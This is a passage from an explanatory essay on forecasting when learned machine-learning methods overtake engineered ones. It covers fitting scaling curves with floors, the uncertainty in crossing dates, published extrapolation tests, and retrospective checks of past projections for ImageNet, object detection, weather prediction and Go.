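With a slope of 0.15, growth in compute accounts for the whole improvement, and anyone could have predicted the takeover by extending the original curve. With a slope of 0.05, the old recipe would still be far behind, and the takeover depended on inventions that no one could have predicted from that curve. The slope can't be determined from the historical record, which contains only the starting error, the final error and the growth in compute, because these are the same in all three rows.

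In practice, the problem is harder because a new method can also change the slope, as the transformer seems to have done, and the engineered method may be improving too. Collecting more historical models helps less than one might expect because recipe and scale change together, as they did in the models Thompson and colleagues surveyed.

An experiment could separate the rows by filling in the third column. It would extend the crossed design of the solver studies by running an old and a new version of both the learned and the engineered method at several compute budgets, with some on each side of the crossing. A power law with a floor has three constants, so fitting a curve takes at least three budgets, and checking the fit takes at least a fourth. The experimenters would have to retune every version at every budget, or they might repeat the mistake in the 2017 translation study. They would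 also have to keep the data the same across versions or vary it separately, as Patel and Han did.

Their grid of recipes and text collections comes closest to this design, but it contains no engineered method. An equivalent test in weather forecasting would retrain the networks of 2020 with Pangu-Weather's compute, and Pangu-Weather with the compute of 2020. It would also run old and new physics models on both coarse and fine grids. If the 2020 networks caught up with the physics model of their time, more compute alone would have been enough.

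Some old recipes may fail outright at the new scale. Patel and Han's training runs were unstable, even at small budgets, when they combined their version of the GPT-3 recipe with one of the text collections. An old recipe's curve ends at the scale where the recipe fails, and the compute-equivalent gain of its successor is undefined beyond that point.

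## Forecasting when a learned method will overtake

A forecaster can predict when a learned method will overtake an engineered one by fitting a curve to each method's performance and finding where the curves cross. The procedure has five steps.

1. Choose one score and one horizontal axis, and measure both methods at several scales, retuning each method at every scale.
2. Fit a curve with a floor to each set of measurements.
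3. Extend both curves until they cross.
4. Divide the compute at the crossing by the compute available now, and turn the ratio into years with an assumed growth rate.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times with slightly different data and assumptions. Report the spread of dates, and how often the curves never cross.

For the last step, the forecaster can randomly resample the measured runs and refit the curves to each resample, but this covers only part of the uncertainty. Mohr and van Rijn (2022), in *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning*, separate measurement noise from uncertainty about the curve model. More runs at the same scales reduce the noise but provide little evidence about which formula holds at untested scales. The repetitions should therefore vary the formula as well as the data.

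### How the error grows with distance

A learned method with r times the engineered method's error needs r^(1/(b−a)) times today's compute to catch up, according to the slope formula, which ignores floors. The table assumes that the slopes differ by 0.05 (plausible range 0.03 to 0.07) and that compute grows fourfold a year.

| Learned error relative to engineered, r | Additional compute needed | Wait | Range |
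|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 7 times | 1.4 years | 1.0 to 2.3 years |
| 1.5 | 3,300 times | 5.8 years | 4.2 to 9.8 years |
| 2 | a million times | 10 years | 7 to 17 years |

The latest date is always 2.3 times as far off as the earliest, because the wait is inversely proportional to the difference in slope. The two dates are about 16 months apart for a 10% gap, which a research group could plan around, but almost ten years apart for a twofold gap.

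Even these ranges may be too narrow. If 0.03 to 0.07 is one standard error on either side of the estimate, the 95% range is roughly 0.01 to 0.09. The wait at r = 2 could then be from less than six years to fifty years. If the range includes zero, the forecast has no latest date.

An error in measuring r shifts the predicted date by the same amount however far away the crossing is. A 3% error shifts it by about five months, which is almost a third of the wait when r is 1.1 but hardly matters when r is 2. Forecasters should therefore prioritize larger test sets and repeated runs when a crossing is near, and measurements over a wider range of scales, which give better estimates of the slopes, when it is far away.

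Better algorithms are the main source of error in distant forecasts. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute language models need to reach a given performance halves every eight months. Suppose the slopes are 0.10 and 0.05, and only the learned method's algorithms improve, at that same rate. The wait at r = 2 then falls from ten years to four.

Floors also make forecasting harder. Suppose an engineered method is stuck at an error of 0.10, while a learned method has an error of 0.20 and is improving at a rate that would imply a slope of 0.15 if it had no floor. Several curves match both the learned method's current error and its rate of improvement.

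| Floor of the learned method | Slope of its reducible error | Additional compute needed | Wait at fourfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 100 times | 3.3 years |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 240 times | 4.0 years |
| 0.08 | 0.25 | 1,300 times | 5.2 years |
| 0.10 or more | 0.30 or more | – | never |

In this example, the curves with steeper slopes cross later or not at all. Curves with higher floors flatten sooner, so measurements over a wide range can distinguish the curves, but a few closely spaced measurements cannot.

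### Extrapolation tests on small datasets

Researchers can test the procedure by hiding the right-hand end of curves they have already measured. Mohr, Viering and colleagues (2023) did this in *LCDB 1.0* with an earlier version of the Learning Curves Database, which covered 20 learners on 246 datasets. They fitted 15 formulas to the first part of each curve and predicted the error at the largest sample. They also included a baseline that assumes the error stays at its last visible value. The table gives average ranks among these 16 methods, where lower is better.

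| Share of the data used for fitting | Power law with a floor | Best formula | No further change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.4 | 6.5 | 7.3 |
| 20% | 7.0 | 6.0 | 6.8 |
| 80% | 7.3 | 5.6 | 5.2 |

In all three rows, the power law with a floor, the formula used throughout the algebra of crossing curves, did slightly worse than assuming no change. The best formulas had four adjustable constants instead of three. They beat that baseline when there was a long way to extrapolate, but not when the fit covered 80% of the data, by which point many curves had levelled off.

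How closely a formula fit the measured points was a poor guide to how well it predicted the final error. The baseline fit those points by far the worst, with an average rank of 15.6, yet over all the tests it predicted the final error better than most of the formulas. Mohr and colleagues caution that they had technical trouble fitting some of the formulas, which may have affected the ranking.

Predicting a crossing is a different task from predicting an error, because only the order of the two methods matters. Kielhöfer (2024), in *Comparing Learning Curve Extrapolation Methods in different Contexts*, tested both tasks on the same database. He compared three ways of extrapolating:

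- The formula method fits an S-shaped curve with four constants, which approaches a power law with a floor at large samples. Mohr and colleagues had found it among the best.
- The analogy method finds the four other datasets on which the same learners' curves began most similarly, and averages their later results.
- The baseline assumes no further change, so it always predicts that the current leader will stay ahead.

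The formula usually predicted accuracy better than the baseline did, but it picked the winner less reliably. The next table, calculated from Kielhöfer's counts for 28,460 comparisons between two learners, shows how often each picked the wrong winner at 4,096 examples.

| Largest sample seen | Current leader | Formula | Analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91 | 23% | 27% | 21% |
| 362 | 15% | 17% | 16% |
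| 2,896 | 4% | 5% | 7% |

The first column of percentages is also the share of pairs that later crossed, because the current leader can lose only if the curves cross. From 362 examples, the formula predicted 41% of the later crossings, and 43% of the crossings it predicted occurred. That is nearly three times the base rate of 15%, so the fitted curves contained some information about future crossings, although more than half of the predicted crossings were wrong.

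These results suggest using fitted curves to adjust a base rate instead of taking the point where they cross as the forecast. Kielhöfer found that analogies worked best when the largest measured sample was less than about a fifth to a tenth of the target size. He got broadly similar results on a much larger particle-physics dataset. *Learning curve extrapolation techniques across extrapolation settings*, a poster by Kielhöfer, Mohr and van Rijn on the same research, also concludes that the formula generally does not beat the baseline.

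*Empirical Gaussian Processes* (2026) reports a stronger result for a method that learns the typical shapes of past curves and how they vary. The method beat power laws and the no-change baseline, in its central predictions and in how well its stated uncertainty matched the outcomes. Its advantage was greatest when it had seen only a small part of a curve. However, the test used curves of performance during training, which may be easier to predict than curves of performance as the dataset grows.

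The type of learner also gives a base rate for crossings. Mohr and colleagues found that gradient boosting and random forests, which combine many decision trees, were very likely to finish ahead of a rival after starting behind it, while the perceptron, a simple linear method, hardly ever did. Even before fitting a curve, a forecaster therefore has reason to expect a crossing if the trailing method is flexible.

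All these comparisons are between learned methods with default settings, mostly on small tables of data. Many of the crossings happened at sample sizes that hardly matter in practice, and Yan and colleagues showed that crossings can mislead a researcher who discards the weakest learners early. A forecast for two carefully tuned methods could be more accurate.

### Predictions within one family of models

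Extrapolation works much better for large neural networks when only their scale changes. In *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Meta tested how well training runs that use little compute predict those that use more. They used a published collection of over 400 language models trained with a consistent recipe, and grouped some runs by the ratio of training text to model size. They held out the eight runs that used the most compute in each of 14 groups and fitted several formulas to the rest.

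The standard formula adds one term for model size N and another for data D to a floor E:

error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

It missed the hidden runs by 2.3% on average. The researchers' own formula, which raises the sum of the two terms to a fitted power before adding the floor, missed by 0.6%. A simple power law with a floor, fitted separately to each group, missed by 1.0%.

Suppose a forecaster makes such a prediction for each of two methods and misses in opposite directions. With a slope difference of 0.05 and compute growing fourfold a year, misses of 0.6% move the predicted crossing date by about two months, and misses of 2.3% move it by about eight. If two thirds of each method's error is a shared floor, the same misses are three times as large relative to the reducible error, and the shifts grow to about six months and two years.

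Those numbers apply to extrapolations about as long as the ones tested. Videau and colleagues also used runs of up to 10^21 operations to predict three larger runs at about 10^22. Their formula missed by 0.7% and the standard one by 5.2%. When they fitted the formulas only to small models and short training runs, the standard one missed by 14.6%, although it had matched those runs quite well. Forecasting a takeover that needs a million times more compute would mean extrapolating much further than any of these tests did.

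Accurate predictions also did not establish the value of the floor. On the published collection, the standard formula gave a floor of 0.45 and the new formula gave 0.03. Videau and colleagues do not conclude that the floor is close to zero, because none of their models was large enough to level off and the data could not separate a real floor from error that was still falling slowly. Two formulas can give nearly the same prediction for the next tenfold increase in compute but opposite predictions about whether a distant crossing will happen.

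In *Practical Scaling Laws*, Bryant and Liu (2026) repeated this kind of test on nine sets of experiments, each time hiding roughly the tenth of the runs that used the most compute. The standard formula's typical error was 2% to 10% on five published collections of language models. It was about 17% for small photographs, 18% for a model trained on simple children's stories, and almost 40% for handwritten digits and for a simulation of fluid flow.

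The last four sets reuse the same examples many times, and the standard formula has no term for overfitting. Bryant and Liu's formula adds such a term and had the lowest error in 16 of 18 tests, typically by a factor of about 1.5 compared with the best alternative. They stress that a fit applies to only one architecture family, data distribution and training recipe. That condition is hard to meet in a long-range forecast, because a field rarely keeps the same recipe for ten years.

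A curve can also bend for reasons unrelated to its floor. In *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026) use a formula whose slope can change at several points, and report considerably more accurate extrapolations than with simpler formulas. They motivate the work by noting that the best methods at small scale often do not remain the best as scale increases. But if a bend lies well beyond the largest measured run, the data may show no sign of it, and a more flexible formula cannot make up for that.

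### The ImageNet and object-detection projections

The 2020 version of *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* projected how much compute deep learning would need to reach certain error rates. It estimated that lowering the best ImageNet error from 11.5%, where it then stood, to 5% would take 100,000 times as much compute and raise the cost of training from about $1 million to about $100 billion. Thompson and colleagues did not expect anyone to pay that. They offered the projection to show how much hardware and algorithms would have to improve.

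The factor of 100,000 depends on an exponent of about 14, which matches the paper's estimate from the 13 models with hardware data. The exponent of 9, from the 51 models with operation counts, would give a factor of about 1,800. The paper's alternative formula, which is exponential, gives a factor of ten trillion.

Later models provide a partial test of the 2020 projection. ViT-G/14, the largest vision transformer in Smith and colleagues' comparison, reached 9.55% error in 2021. They estimate that training it would take 280,000 core-hours on Google's TPU v4 chips. Each core can perform at most about 1.4×10^14 operations a second, so the total is at most 1.4×10^23. The projection starts from 10^23 operations at 11.5% error, and an exponent of 14 implies that reaching 9.55% would take about 13 times as many. ViT-G/14 therefore needed roughly a tenth of the projected compute. The comparison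 is rough because the projection rounds its starting point to a power of ten.

Google's CoCa model lowered the error to 9.0% in 2022, still far from 5%. The 5% target may also be unsuitable. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller estimated in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* (2021) that at least 6% of the labels in the ImageNet validation set are wrong, so a network can achieve an error below 6% only if it reproduces some of those mistakes. A formula without a floor on the error gives an estimate of what it would take to reach any target, including one that better recognition alone cannot reach.

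The projection for object detection failed more clearly. The error is 100 minus the average precision, and the best system in 2020 had an error of 46.7%. Under Thompson and colleagues' power law, lowering it to 30% would take a billion times more compute, and lowering it to 34% would take about three million times more, or about 3×10^29 operations. A detector called Co-DETR reached 34% in 2023, when the largest training runs of any kind used thousands of times less compute than the projection required for that error.

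Better methods explain part of this failure, but the exponent was also unreliable. Thompson and colleagues later revised it from about 50 to 16, which would reduce the three-million-fold increase to about 160-fold.

### Forecasts for weather and Go

In *Can Deep Learning Beat Numerical Weather Prediction?* (2021), Martin Schultz and colleagues thought it conceivable that learned models would one day make physics models of the weather obsolete, but said this would first require several fundamental breakthroughs. Pangu-Weather and GraphCast overtook the best single physics forecast two years later.

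The review was only partly wrong. Forecast accuracy improved much sooner than its caution suggested, but the review was about whether deep learning could replace the whole system, including the analysis. That replacement was still unfinished in 2026, because leading learned models relied on physics models for the analysis.

Fitted curves would have predicted too late a crossing. In 2020, Rasp and Thuerey's network had about 1.5 times the physics model's error in forecasting pressure height five days ahead. With the slope difference and growth rate assumed in the first table, the predicted time to crossing would have been 5.8 years, with a range of 4.2 to 9.8. The crossing actually took about three years.

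In hindsight, the assumed slope difference of 0.05 looks surprisingly accurate. It implies that closing the gap would take about 3,000 times as much compute, and Pangu-Weather used about 3,000 times as many processor-hours as the 2020 networks. The predicted date was wrong because large companies entered the field and spending jumped. A 3,000-fold increase takes almost six years if compute grows fourfold a year, but it happened in three.

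Even this agreement is probably a coincidence. FuXi closed the gap with about 60 times the processor-hours of the 2020 networks. If compute alone had closed it, the slope difference would have to be about 0.10. Design changes also helped, so a forecaster in 2020 could have picked the right slope while wrongly assuming that compute alone would close the gap.

The forecast for Go was about when a program would overtake the best human players, so it tests only whether people could foresee the rise of the learned curve. Rémi Coulom had written Crazy Stone, one of the strongest Go programs before deep learning. In 2014 he told *Wired* that a program might beat a top professional without a handicap in about ten years, though he disliked making predictions. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol less than two years later, in March 2016.

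Ten years was a reasonable guess for programs that relied on random simulations. AlphaGo added neural networks that judged positions and suggested moves, and nobody could have used measurements of the older programs to predict how well that combination would work.

People tend to remember the takeovers that came surprisingly early, so these cases don't show that all takeovers do. In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39.

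### When better performance leads to adoption

*Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005), by Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis, tested the crossing-curves model outside AI, using performance histories of 14 technologies in four markets, including computer memory and printers. Performance tended to stay level for long periods and then jump, rather than follow the S-shaped curve of the standard account. Rival technologies sometimes crossed more than once and sometimes not at all, whereas in the standard account the new technology starts below the old one, crosses it once and ends above it.

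A stepped curve is hard to extrapolate because a fit made during a level stretch will look like a plateau, and one made just after a jump will look like a steep slope. Sood and Tellis plotted performance over calendar time, so their steps may combine steady scaling with sudden improvements in design, as historical AI benchmarks do.

In *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution* (2016), Ron Adner and Rahul Kapoor studied how long better technologies took to replace older ones in ten transitions between generations of the equipment that prints circuits onto computer chips, from 1972 to 2009. They argue that the pace depends on the surrounding components and services as well as on the competing technologies. A new technology spreads slowly if it is held back until other parts of the system improve. An old one lasts longer if improvements elsewhere make it better. Substitution is slowest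 when both conditions hold, and the ten transitions largely fitted this account.

Both conditions appear in the cases described earlier. Better observations have helped physics-based weather models last, and regulators may hold back neural networks in car insurance. A forecast of the performance crossing does not predict when an organisation will adopt the learned method or stop using the engineered one.

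Cost can separate these dates further. Mohr and van Rijn describe utility curves, which weigh a model's performance against the cost of its training and data. Two methods' utility curves may cross much later than their error curves if the learned method needs expensive labels, or earlier if it is cheaper to run. A weather service that needs hundreds of forecasts a day might reasonably choose a slightly less accurate learned model because the savings would let it run a much larger ensemble.
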